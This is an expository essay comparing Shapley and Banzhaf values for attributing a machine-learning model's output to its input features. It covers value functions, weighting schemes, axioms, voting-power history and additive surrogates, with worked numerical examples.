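# Shapley and Banzhaf values as measures of how much a feature matters to a model's output

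## How the two rules score a feature

Feature attribution divides one output of a machine-learning model among the inputs behind it. A bank's model might take features such as an applicant's income, age and debts and return an estimated risk of default. An attribution method then gives each feature a positive or negative number for that applicant. Two rules for calculating these numbers come from cooperative game theory, the study of what each member of a group adds to what the group can achieve. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published one in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff, and the lawyer John Banzhaf published the other in 1965 in an article about weighted voting.

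Both rules score a feature by comparing the model's output with and without it for every selection of the other features, then averaging the differences. They differ only in how much weight they give each selection. The choice of weights often makes little difference, but it can reverse the ranking of two features.

The Shapley value is by far the more common choice in machine learning. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built their SHAP method on it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form. Researchers took up Banzhaf values more slowly. When Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) compared the two rules in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, each earlier experiment they could find with Banzhaf values covered a single dataset.

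### What the model does without a feature

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so computing the output "without income" requires putting something in income's place. The value function defines what to substitute. It assigns a number v(S) to every set S of features, called a coalition, to represent the model's output when only the features in S are known. When every feature is known, v is the prediction for the applicant. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three versions that recur in the literature. In the formulas below, f is the model and x is the input to explain.

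The simplest version uses a fixed baseline. The analyst picks one reference input x′, keeps x's own values for the features in S, and takes the rest from x′:

v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere)

This takes one run of the model per coalition, but the baseline x′ is hard to choose. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against an all-zeros baseline because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. For a variable such as gender, zero is whichever category someone coded as zero. Using an average person as the baseline avoids this problem but creates another, because an applicant of average height and weight then scores exactly zero for both features.

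The marginal expectation replaces the single reference with many:

v(S) = E[f(x on S, X elsewhere)]

Here X is a random case from the data, drawn without regard to the applicant's known values. In practice, as in *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026), the analyst takes a background set of cases, combines the applicant's values on S with each case's values on the other features, and averages the model's outputs on the resulting inputs. When S is empty, v is the average prediction over the background set. Here "marginal" is a term from probability, unrelated to the marginal contributions introduced below.

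The conditional expectation averages only over cases that match the applicant on S:

v(S) = E[f(X), given that X = x on S]

The conditional version excludes impossible combinations, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of work experience, but the analyst must estimate how every subset of the features relates to the rest. This is hard when there are many features. According to Sarpong and Commey, the marginal and conditional versions agree only if the features are statistically independent.

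Examples with two features show how much the choice of v can affect the scores. With two features, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are always equal, so any difference must come from v. Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and each feature scores 0.5. With the baseline (1, 0), feature 1 already has its final value, so it scores 0 and feature 2 scores 1.

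Suppose a model returns x₁ and never uses x₂, in data where x₂ always equals x₁ and both are 1 in half of the rows. At (1, 1), the marginal expectation gives feature 1 a score of 0.5 and feature 2 a score of zero. Under the conditional expectation, knowing either feature determines the output, so each scores 0.25. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* reports the same effect in a linear model, where a feature with a coefficient of zero scored as high as one the model used. Someone auditing which inputs the model uses would call feature 2's score of 0.25 wrong, but someone interested in how much x₂ helps an observer predict the output would not.

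Readers cannot always tell from a method's name which version produced its scores. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, then offered the marginal expectation as a computable approximation that assumes the features are independent.

The choice of value function v is separate from the weighting. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) keeps Shapley's weights and studies three ways of extending them to models. Karczmarz and colleagues compute both Shapley and Banzhaf values from the same v. Comparing Shapley scores under one value function with Banzhaf scores under another would give no evidence about the weights. The value function also does not have to be a model output. In *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) let v(S) be the predictive performance of a model retrained on only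 the features in S. The weights stay the same, but the scores apply to a whole dataset instead of a single prediction.

### The weights

Suppose v is settled and there are n features. The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S with i added) minus v(S). A semivalue is a weighted average of these contributions in which the weight λ depends only on the number of features in S:

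score of i = sum, over all coalitions S without i, of λ(size of S) × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

The weights are non-negative and add up to one over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions. For a coalition of k features they are:

- Shapley value: λ(k) = k! (n − 1 − k)! / n!
- Banzhaf value: λ(k) = 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹
- Binomial semivalue: λ(k) = pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ, for some p between 0 and 1

Each formula corresponds to a way of drawing a coalition at random. For the Shapley value, the coalition is the set of features that come before feature i in a random ordering of all n features. Feature i is equally likely to land in any position, so the coalition is equally likely to have any size from 0 to n − 1, and each size receives a total weight of 1/n. For the Banzhaf value, a fair coin toss decides whether each of the other features joins the coalition. Every coalition is then equally likely, but far more coalitions are middle-sized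 than very small or very large, so the middle sizes receive more of the total weight.

The binomial semivalue, also called the weighted Banzhaf value, averages a feature's effect over random sets of the other features, where each is included independently with probability p. At p = 1/2 it is the Banzhaf value. As p falls towards 0, the score approaches the effect of the feature on its own. As p rises towards 1, it approaches the leave-one-out score, which is the change in output from removing one feature from the complete input. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) lists the leave-one-out score beside the Shapley and Banzhaf values as a common semivalue.

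For a feature with ten others around it, the weights fall as follows.

| Other features known | Coalitions of each size | Shapley weight of each size | Banzhaf weight of each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 1 | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 or 9 | 10 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 or 8 | 45 | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| 3 or 7 | 120 | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| 4 or 6 | 210 | 9.1% | 20.5% |
| 5 | 252 | 9.1% | 24.6% |

With ten other features, a context can include from 0 to 10 of them, and Shapley's rule gives each of these eleven sizes a weight of 1/11. Banzhaf's rule gives about 24.6% to size 5 and about 0.1% to size 10, the complete context, which measures the effect of removing the feature from the complete input. Sizes 4 to 6 together carry 65.6% of the Banzhaf weight and 27.3% of the Shapley weight. The ratio between the two rules' weights for the complete context grows as features are added. With a hundred other features,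 its Shapley weight is 1/101 and its Banzhaf weight is 1/2¹⁰⁰, which is negligible in practice.

### One coin for all the features, or one each

The Shapley value does not belong to the binomial family once there are three or more features, but it is the average of that family. The result goes back to the game theorist Guillermo Owen, whose 1972 construction Liu and colleagues use for their sampling method. Write e(p) for the binomial semivalue of a feature at a given p. Then

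Banzhaf value = e(1/2)

Shapley value = the integral of e(p) from p = 0 to p = 1

The proof is that the average of pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ over all p between 0 and 1 is k! (n − 1 − k)! / n!, which is Shapley's weight. One can therefore draw a Shapley coalition without ordering the features, by picking p uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and then including each of the other features independently with probability p.

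*Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) obtains both values by averaging over an unknown p. If each feature has its own p, independent of the others and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average is the Banzhaf value. If all the features share one such p, the average is the Shapley value. Under either rule, another feature is known with probability 1/2. Once one of the others turns out to be known, the probability for the next stays at 1/2 under Banzhaf's rule but rises to 2/3 under Shapley's, because a high shared p has become more likely.

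Owen's formula shows that the Shapley value, like the Banzhaf value, is the expected change in the prediction when a feature is added, and that it can be defined without orderings. This contradicts part of the argument by Karczmarz and colleagues that the Banzhaf value is more intuitive because it has this meaning, while the Shapley value rests on orderings of the features and has no such straightforward reading. The shared coin is harder to justify, since there is no obvious reason why knowing an applicant's income should go along with knowing their age. A defender of the Shapley value can reply that p, the coin's probability of including a feature, marks a stage of an inquiry, from knowing nothing to knowing everything, and that a good score should give early, middle and late stages equal weight.

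### Four features and a reversed ranking

The two rules can rank features differently even in a model with only four features. Suppose we explain the output of f = 0.35 x₁ + 1.2 x₂ x₃ x₄ at the input (1, 1, 1, 1), using a fixed baseline of all zeros. Then v(S) is 0.35 if feature 1 is in S, plus 1.2 if features 2, 3 and 4 are all in S.

Feature 1 adds 0.35 whatever other features are known, so any weighted average of its contributions, including its score under either rule, is 0.35. Feature 2 adds 1.2 when features 3 and 4 are both known, and nothing otherwise. Under Banzhaf's rule, each of those two features is known with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Both are therefore known with probability 1/4, and feature 2 scores 0.3. Under Shapley's rule, the features are added in a random order. Feature 2 comes after both 3 and 4 with probability 1/3, so it scores 0.4. By symmetry, features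 3 and 4 get the same scores as feature 2.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Shapley's rule ranks feature 1 last, while Banzhaf's ranks it first. The Shapley scores add up to 1.55, the difference between the model's output when all features are known and when none are. The Banzhaf scores add up to 1.25. Researchers disagree about whether scores should add up to the full difference, a property called efficiency.

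Under a binomial semivalue with parameter p, features 3 and 4 are both known with probability p², so feature 2 scores 1.2p². The ranking changes when this score passes 0.35, at p ≈ 0.54, slightly above Banzhaf's p = 0.5. Shapley's rule averages 1.2p² over all p from 0 to 1, which gives 0.4, the same score as a binomial semivalue with p ≈ 0.58. This average is higher than the score at p = 0.5 because 1.2p² curves upwards, so values of p above 0.5 raise the average more than values below 0.5 lower it.

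Both rankings are correct. When no other features are known, feature 1 is worth 0.35 and feature 2 is worth nothing. When all the other features are known, feature 1 is still worth 0.35, but feature 2 is worth 1.2. The rules disagree because they weight these situations differently.

The disagreement also depends on the value function. Suppose the model and input stay the same, but unknown features are filled in by marginal expectation, with each feature independently equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Feature 1 then scores 0.175 under both rules, because a random case would supply the value 1 half the time anyway. Features 2, 3 and 4 each score 0.35 under Shapley's rule and 0.3375 under Banzhaf's, so both rules rank them well above feature 1. In this example, switching from a zero baseline to an average over cases affects the Banzhaf ranking more than the choice of weights does.

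### The contribution-by-size curve

A feature's contribution-by-size curve makes it easier to see when the two rules will give different scores. It plots the feature's marginal contribution, averaged over coalitions of the same size, against the number of other features known. A semivalue is a weighted average of the curve's heights, so it depends on v only through this curve.

For feature 2 in the example with the zero baseline, the first two points are zero because it contributes nothing when at most one other feature is known. Three coalitions contain exactly two of the other features: {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {3, 4}. Feature 2 completes the set only when it joins {3, 4}, where it contributes 1.2, so the average contribution is 1.2/3 = 0.4. When all three other features are known, feature 2 contributes 1.2.

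| Other features known | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution of feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Shapley weight | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf weight | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

The curve is flat at first and then rises steeply. The Shapley value is the plain average of the four heights, 0.4. The Banzhaf value is a weighted average that gives more weight to the two middle heights, and it comes to 0.3.

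Both rules draw coalitions with the same mean size, (n − 1)/2, which is 1.5 here. Each score is an average of the curve's heights, and on a straight line that average depends only on the mean size. The two scores are therefore equal whenever the curve is straight, however steep it is, as with feature 1, whose curve stays level at 0.35. The scores can differ only when the curve bends, because Shapley's coalition sizes are more spread out. With three other features, the variance of the coalition size is 1.25 under Shapley's rule and 0.75 under Banzhaf's. The curve of feature 2 is 0.2k² − 0.2k, where k is the number of other features known, so the gap between its scores, 0.4 and 0.3, equals 0.2 times the difference in variance. Under the marginal expectation, the same feature's curve is 0.15, 0.25, 0.4, 0.6, which is close to straight, and the gap shrinks to 0.0125. A bend can have a larger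 effect when there are more features, because the variances differ more. With ten others, they are 10 and 2.5.

The Shapley and Banzhaf scores can agree even when a feature's contribution depends heavily on what else is known. This can happen when the curve bends one way in its lower half and the opposite way in its upper half, so that the effects cancel.

Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) measured real curves of this kind in *Seeing Through Distractions*. They stamped a red marker on every dog picture and some of the cat pictures in an image-classification task, and tracked the marker's average contribution to the "cat" score as more of the rest of the picture was revealed. The contribution fell almost in a straight line, and they saw the same pattern in photographs from the Salient ImageNet collection. Where that holds, the marker's Shapley and Banzhaf values should nearly coincide. But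 they studied features that lower the score of the correct class once the whole picture is visible, so their results give little evidence about the curves of features in general.

### Informational importance and faithfulness

There are two standards for judging which rule is better. The phrase "informational importance" comes from work on voting. *The Prediction value* (Koster, Kurz and colleagues, 2013) starts from a probability distribution over coalitions and defines the importance of member i as the expected v(S) given that i belongs to S, minus the expected v(S) given that i does not. This difference counts everything an observer learns from i's decision, including what it reveals about the other members. In the paper's data on the Dutch parliament from 2008 to 2010, a party with 25 seats and a party with one seat always voted together. Both have an importance of 0.217 because knowing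 either vote in advance was equally useful, although their Banzhaf values are 0.306 and 0.013.

Koster and colleagues prove that a semivalue can match this measure, for some distribution over coalitions, only if it is a binomial semivalue with p strictly between 0 and 1. This requires the weight on a single coalition to change by the same factor with each extra member. The Banzhaf value meets this condition because it weights all coalitions equally, which makes the factor 1. With three or more features, the Shapley value's weights don't change by a constant factor. For four features, they are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4 as the coalition grows from zero to three other features.

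In the four-feature example with the zero baseline, Koster and colleagues' measure gives feature 1 a score of 0.71, of which 0.36 comes from a product that doesn't include feature 1. The reason is again the shared coin. All four features are drawn with the same p, so the chance that features 2, 3 and 4 are all known is 2/5 if feature 1 is known and 1/10 if it is unknown.

Banzhaf's rule wins outright on that definition, but the definition suits voters better than features. An observer can learn from one party's vote how others will vote, whereas the analyst decides which features to hide, so the presence of income in the coalition isn't evidence of anything. A broader definition fits attribution better. It defines informational importance as the average change in the model's expected output when a feature becomes known, over a stated distribution of what else is known. Both rules meet this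 definition, each with its own distribution, so the dispute is about which distribution to state. The definition applies most literally under the conditional expectation, where v(S) is what a well-informed observer who knew only S would expect the model to return. Under a fixed baseline, v(S) is the output for one made-up input, so it is an "expected" output only in a loose sense.

Faithfulness concerns how well the scores predict what the model does when someone removes or changes features. It has no agreed definition, and tests define it differently. Lundberg and Lee used it to mean the fit between a simple explanatory model and the original over a weighted sample of altered inputs. Liu and colleagues use "deletion faithfulness", which means that removing the features a method ranks highest should do the most damage to a retrained model. They treat this separately from closeness to the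 Shapley value, reasonably, because the exact Shapley ranking was the most faithful in only one of the four settings where they could compute it. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is the most faithful.

The four-feature example, again with the zero baseline, shows one way that two reasonable tests of the same scores on the same model can favor different rankings. When a single feature is removed from the complete input, the output drops most if that feature is 2, 3 or 4, as the Shapley ranking predicts. Adding a single feature to the empty baseline changes the output only if it is feature 1, as the Banzhaf ranking predicts.

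## Arguments from axioms and from voting power

Since reasonable tests can favor either ranking, many researchers instead defend a rule by stating axioms, properties that any sensible score should have, and proving that only one rule satisfies them all. Both the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value have such proofs. The proofs share most of their axioms, so the dispute is about the few that differ and about whether axioms written for players in a game suit the features of a model.

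### The axioms both rules satisfy

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, asked which rules remain if one drops the requirement that the scores add up to the total. They kept four axioms, which read as follows for features:

- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two value functions, each feature's score is the same weighted sum of its two scores. The scores for an average of 100 decision trees are then the average of the trees' scores.
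- Symmetry: renaming the features changes only the names on the scores.
- Monotonicity: if making more features known never lowers v, no feature has a negative score.
- Projection: if v simply adds a fixed amount for each known feature, each feature's score is its own amount.

For a fixed number of features, the rules that satisfy all four axioms are exactly the semivalues. The axioms don't restrict the weights any further, so even the leave-one-out score satisfies them.

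If one rule has to cover problems of every size, adding a feature that the model ignores must not change the other features' scores. Dubey and colleagues prove that only averages of binomial semivalues meet this condition. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing a probability distribution for p, and the four axioms don't favor Shapley's uniform distribution over Banzhaf's fixed value of 1/2.

### Adding up and merging

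Requiring efficiency selects the Shapley value over the Banzhaf value, because the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue. Efficiency means that the scores sum to v(all features) − v(no features). If the features become known one at a time, in any order, each contributes the change in v at its step, and these changes sum to that difference. A feature's Shapley score is its average contribution over all orders, and averaging preserves the sum.

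The deciding axiom for the Banzhaf value concerns mergers. Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, kept the semivalue axioms and added a condition now known as 2-efficiency. If two players merge into one, who joins a coalition or stays out as a unit, the merged player's score must equal the sum of the two separate scores. Nowak (1997), in *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom*, showed that Lehrer's condition still singles out the Banzhaf value when a requirement about marginal contributions replaces additivity.

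The earlier four-feature model, f = 0.35 x₁ + 1.2 x₂ x₃ x₄ with a baseline of zeros, shows the effect. Suppose the analyst treats features 3 and 4 as one, perhaps because their columns record the same fact.

| | Shapley, separate | Shapley, merged | Banzhaf, separate | Banzhaf, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Feature 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Features 3 and 4 together | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
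| Total | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.55 |

Under Shapley's rule, the pair loses a quarter of its credit by merging. Under Banzhaf's rule, it keeps exactly what it had. To see why, take any set T of the other features. Feature 3's Banzhaf score gives equal weight to the cases where feature 4 is unknown and known, and the reverse holds for feature 4. Their scores therefore add up to the average, over all T, of

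½[v(T, 3) − v(T)] + ½[v(T, 3, 4) − v(T, 4)] + ½[v(T, 4) − v(T)] + ½[v(T, 3, 4) − v(T, 3)] = v(T, 3, 4) − v(T)

The terms with only one of the two features cancel, which in general happens only when the probability is one half.

This property looks useful for explanations because analysts routinely group pixels into patches and columns into themes, but it applies only to the merged pair. In the example, feature 2's Banzhaf score doubles although the model has not changed. The property also covers only one merger at a time. Treating features 2, 3 and 4 as a single feature gives it a score of 1.2, against 0.9 for the three separately. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, advise against directly comparing scores from different groupings, because a new grouping creates a new game.

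### Power as influence and power as a share of a prize

People used both rules to measure voting power long before anyone applied them to models. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, trace the idea behind Banzhaf's measure to the British geneticist Lionel Penrose, who published it in 1946. Penrose supposed that every voter tosses a fair coin and asked how often a given voter ends up on the winning side. A voter with no power wins half the time by luck, so he doubled the success rate and subtracted one. The result equals the probability that this voter's vote decides the outcome.

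In 1958, for example, France, Germany and Italy each had four votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands each had two, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed twelve votes to pass. Belgium was on the winning side in 38 of the 64 possible combinations of votes, so its power was 2 × 38/64 − 1, or 3/16. Luxembourg was on the winning side in 32, so its power was zero. The other countries' votes always added up to an even number, so Luxembourg's one vote could never raise the total from below twelve to twelve.

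Most voting researchers overlooked Penrose's work. In 1954 Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik applied the Shapley value to voting, and their index became the standard. Banzhaf independently reinvented the essentials of Penrose's measure in 1965, and the sociologist James Coleman devised close variants in 1971.

Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Shapley and Banzhaf values measure different things. In their account, Penrose and Banzhaf measured a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes, while Shapley and Shubik estimated a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. Coleman had already objected that most votes have no such prize, because a collective decision has consequences for everyone that the winners cannot divide among themselves.

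In a committee of three with a unanimity rule, a member decides the outcome only if both others vote yes, which has probability 1/4. Under majority rule, a member decides it whenever the other two disagree, which has probability 1/2. But each member's expected share of a prize is 1/3 under both rules, since three equal members split the same prize.

Felsenthal and Machover (2005), in *Voting power measurement*, complain that scholars came to treat influence like money, as a quantity that people can add up and share out. In the 1958 Council, the separate powers of France, Germany and Belgium sum to 0.8125, but a bloc of the three would have had a power of 0.75. Lehrer's axiom still holds here, since France and Germany together would have had 0.625, the sum of their powers. But their merger would have cut Belgium's power from 0.1875 to 0.125, so Belgium would have added only 0.125 to the bloc's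 power by joining.

### From voters to features

A prediction is more like the passing of a bill than the winning of a prize, because features do not bargain and receive no payoff. The committee of three has a close counterpart in loan approval. Suppose one bank requires an applicant to pass all three checks, and another requires any two of the three. For an applicant who passes all three, with "fail" as the baseline, v rises from 0 to 1 at both banks, and each check has a Shapley value of 1/3. Each check's Banzhaf value is 1/4 at the strict bank and 1/2 at the lenient one, which is how often that check would change the decision if the others were equally likely to pass or fail.

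Two assumptions of the voting argument do not carry over to features, however. Penrose's coin toss stands for ignorance of how people will vote, and Felsenthal and Machover defend it on that ground because they want to measure only the power that comes from the rules. With features, the analyst decides what to hide, so the coin toss does not represent ignorance, and p = 1/2 needs another defense, such as the fit of a simple approximating model. Voting rules also ensure that an extra yes vote never defeats a proposal, but models often lack the equivalent property. A large debt may raise the estimated risk for one kind of applicant and lower it for another, and the two effects can cancel. In such a model, a Banzhaf value near zero does not show that a feature rarely matters.

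The Shapley value also makes sense without a prize. In 2005, the economists Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano proposed starting from a probability distribution over the ways all the voters can divide into yes and no, then asking how likely a voter is to be decisive, given that the voter says yes or given that the voter says no. As Koster and colleagues describe the result, both conditional probabilities equal the Banzhaf value if all divisions are equally likely. Each can also equal the Shapley value, but only under a distribution that differs between the two. With three voters, the probability given a yes vote equals the Shapley value only if one, two or three people vote yes with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. For the probability given a no vote, zero, one or two people must vote yes with probabilities 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11.

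That is a problem for anyone who wants a single account of how people vote, but it matters much less for features, because the analyst makes the feature in question known and unknown in turn. Only the distribution over the other features affects the result, and Shapley's shared coin provides that distribution. With that coin, a check is decisive with probability p² at the strict bank and 2p(1 − p) at the lenient one. Both probabilities average 1/3 when p is uniform between 0 and 1, so the equal Shapley values also measure average influence. The distinction between influence and prize discredits the common explanation of the Shapley value as a fair reward for each feature's work, but it doesn't settle which contexts to use.

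### Should the scores account for the whole prediction?

Efficiency has a practical appeal even when there is no prize to divide. Suppose a bank's model predicts a default risk of 10% on average and 30% for one applicant. Efficient scores divide the difference of 20 percentage points among income, debts and the other features with nothing left over, so the applicant can read each score as that feature's share of the difference. Banzhaf scores are also in percentage points, but they may add up to 12 or 35. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) regard efficiency as the one property an attribution rule must have, because it ties the scores to the quantity under study. They suggest that efficiency explains most of SHAP's appeal.

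Banzhaf scores can add up to much more or much less than the change in the output. Take a model that returns 1 if at least 51 of 101 yes-or-no features are present and 0 otherwise, and explain an input that has all of them against a baseline that has none. A feature changes the output only when exactly 50 of the other 100 are present. Under Banzhaf's rule this has a probability of about 0.08, so the scores add up to about 8, although the output rose by only 1. If the model instead returns the product of eleven such features, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/1024, and the scores add up to only about 1% of the output. Dubey and colleagues prove a general result behind the first example. The absolute values of the Shapley scores never add up to more than the total rise and fall in v, suitably measured, but no fixed multiple of that total limits the corresponding sum for Banzhaf scores once the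 number of players can grow.

For decades, voting theorists divided Banzhaf scores by their sum and scaled them to the right total, but Felsenthal and Machover warn that the rescaled scores are comparable only within one voting rule. When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, Ireland's rescaled score rose although its chance of deciding a vote fell. Rescaling would also give each check 1/3 at both banks, which would remove the difference that was an argument for Banzhaf's rule. It breaks linearity too, and it is impossible when the scores sum to zero.

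The case against the efficiency axiom begins with Dubey and colleagues, who consider it natural for fair division but not for describing what it is like to hold a given role in a game. If an applicant passes exactly two checks at the lenient bank, each of the two is decisive, so their influences overlap and there is no reason for their probabilities of being decisive to sum to one. Similarly, in the earlier example, removing any one of features 2, 3 and 4 from the complete input lowers the output by the full 1.2, yet a score of 0.4 for each splits that loss three ways.

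A correct total is also weak evidence of a correct split. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a large family of efficient rules, the Weber set, in which the analyst may assign any probabilities to the orderings of the features. An analyst who always adds the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 credits feature 4 with the entire 1.2 and features 2 and 3 with nothing, yet the scores still add up to 1.55. An impossibility theorem limits what efficient, linear methods can reveal about how a model responds to changes in a feature.

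Efficiency is useful when people will add up the scores, as in an itemized explanation of a loan decision. The constraint has no obvious purpose when someone wants to know which features affect the output most.

### A Banzhaf-like measure for classifiers

Some researchers have written new axioms for machine learning instead of borrowing old ones. In *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015) wanted one number for each feature's influence on how an unknown classifier had sorted a whole dataset of people into two groups. A feature could have any number of states, such as three age brackets.

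One attempt to measure a feature's influence on a classifier began with axioms close to the traditional ones. Relabeling the features or their states should not matter, a feature that never affects the outcome should score zero, and the scores for a sum of two functions should be the sums of their scores. The only measure that satisfies all of these gives every feature zero. The proof starts with classifiers that accept exactly one profile. Relabeling states turns any such classifier into any other, so a given feature must have the same score on all of them. Adding the classifiers for all profiles that differ only in, say, age gives a classifier that ignores age. Age must therefore score zero on the sum, and since its score is the same on each classifier in the sum, it must score zero on each. Every classifier is a sum of single-profile classifiers, so age scores zero on every classifier,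 and the same argument applies to every other feature.

Datta and colleagues then replaced additivity with a weaker condition. If an analyst keeps the accepted cases fixed and observes two separate batches of rejected ones, a feature's influence on the combined data should be the sum of its influences on each batch. The same should hold with accepted and rejected cases swapped. Only one measure, up to a constant factor, satisfies this condition and the other axioms. It counts how often changing a feature's state, with everything else held fixed, changes the classification. When every feature has two states and the data contain every combination, this is the Banzhaf index before rescaling.

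The axiom about relabeling states excludes Shapley's weights here. If someone recodes the strict bank's third check so that 1 means "fail", the first check's Shapley value drops from 1/3 to 1/6, because the bank now approves a profile with two ones instead of three, and Shapley's weights depend on the number of ones. Its Banzhaf value stays at 1/4. This is a strong argument for Banzhaf's rule for a feature such as gender, where neither state counts as "present". It is much weaker for explaining a single prediction, where the two states are "known" and "unknown" and nobody would want to swap them. The measure counts every change as positive, so it gives the strength of an influence but not its direction.

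Datta and colleagues tested their measure by simulating 1,200 web users who differed in gender, age and language, and collecting the 32,451 advertisements that Google showed them on a BBC news page. The highest influence of any feature on any advertisement was 0.167, for language, on a Spanish-language advertisement that only users with Spanish settings received. The average influence of language across the advertisements was 0.033. The measure thus found an obvious effect, and they call the results illustrative. They did not compare the measure with a Shapley-based score. They point out that an ordinary dataset may contain no two people who differ in only one feature, which would leave the measure with no pairs to count.

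In *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems*, Davila-Pena, Saavedra-Nieves and Casas-Méndez (2025) extended the measure to features that come in dependent groups, and they also derived their version from axioms. When features and outcomes have two states, it matches the Banzhaf–Owen value, in which one coin toss decides whether to include each outside group as a whole and a separate toss decides for each other member of the feature's own group. In 2022, Davila-Pena and other co-authors had published a Shapley-based measure for classification, with a set of axioms that characterizes it. Researchers can evidently find plausible axioms for either rule, and the 2025 team writes that the better choice depends on the problem.

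### When every score is zero

Naudot and colleagues checked the Shapley and Banzhaf values, among other indices, against seven principles. Both treat interchangeable features alike, give zero to irrelevant ones and ignore the features' names. Only efficiency separates them. Both fail the three remaining principles, which Naudot and colleagues include for their relevance to explanation:

- Success: unless v is zero everywhere, at least one feature has a score other than zero.
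- Counterfactuality: a feature's score has the same sign as its leave-one-out score.
- Quantitative counterfactuality: the two scores are equal.

The example given for Banzhaf's failure on success is a game with three features in which v is 1 when one or two features are known, and 0 when none or all are. A feature adds 1 when it comes first, adds nothing when it comes second, and subtracts 1 when it comes last. The gains and losses cancel, so every Banzhaf value is zero.

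The Shapley values in this game are also zero, so the example doesn't count against Banzhaf's rule alone. Naudot and colleagues use a different game to show that the Shapley value fails, but the Banzhaf values in that game are zero too. Neither of their examples distinguishes the two rules, although other games with three interchangeable features do.

| v is 1 when the number of known features is | Each Shapley value | Each Banzhaf value |
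|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| exactly 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

In the second game, v is 1 when an odd number of features are known. Banzhaf's rule gives half its weight to the middle step, where v falls, and this exactly offsets the rises on either side. In the third game, v rises at the middle step and falls at the last. Shapley's rule weights these two steps equally and gives a score of zero, while Banzhaf's extra weight on the middle step gives a positive score. Each rule can therefore give a feature a score of zero when the other does not. However, because the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, its scores are never all zero when the full prediction differs from the starting point.

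These cancellations can occur only if v sometimes falls as more features become known. Naudot and colleagues prove that both rules satisfy success if v never falls, and counterfactuality if v always rises. The second result gives little reassurance in practice because it covers only cases in which every feature raises the output in every context.

### What the axioms leave open

Il Idrissi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the axioms govern how a rule condenses the values v assigns to all the coalitions into one number per feature, but not the choice of v. No rule can correct for a badly chosen v, so a proof that the Shapley value is the only rule with certain properties gives little reason to trust a particular set of SHAP scores.

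The model f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with correlated features, shows how the scores depend on the choice of value function v. If v is the conditional expectation, the Shapley value of feature 1 contains extra terms that depend on the correlation and on feature 2, although the correlation appears nowhere in the model. With another value function, which adjusts for the dependence between the features, the score of feature 1 is x₁ + x₁x₂/2. Both sets of scores satisfy Shapley's axioms. Shapley and Banzhaf values are always equal when there are only two features, so switching to Banzhaf's weights would not remove the extra terms.

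Their position still rests on an axiom, since they keep efficiency while discounting the rest. One of their examples shows that the choice of rule can matter more than they allow. A model adds two independent features, x₁ and x₂, and ignores a third that has correlation ρ with x₁. They let v be the share of the output's variance that the known features explain. The ignored feature has a Shapley value of ρ²/4, or 0.16 when ρ is 0.8. A different efficient rule, which divides credit in proportion to what each feature adds to the others, gives it zero. Banzhaf's rule also gives it ρ²/4, so someone who objects to crediting an unused feature would have to choose a rule other than these two or change v.

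## Which scores best predict the model on random subsets of features

Researchers have found plausible axioms for both rules, so it makes sense to judge the scores by what they can do, such as predict the model. Take the scores of the features in a subset S, add them up, add a constant, and compare the result with v(S). The formula

u(S) = b₀ + the sum of bᵢ over the features i in S

is an additive surrogate, a simple stand-in for the model. It has n + 1 numbers to choose, the intercept b₀ and one slope bᵢ per feature, while v has 2ⁿ values. It usually can't match them all, so the analyst has to decide which subsets matter most. That decision determines which scores come out best.

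### When every subset counts equally

Hammer and Holzman (1992) showed in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* that the Banzhaf values are the slopes that minimize the surrogate's mean squared error over all 2ⁿ subsets, weighted equally.

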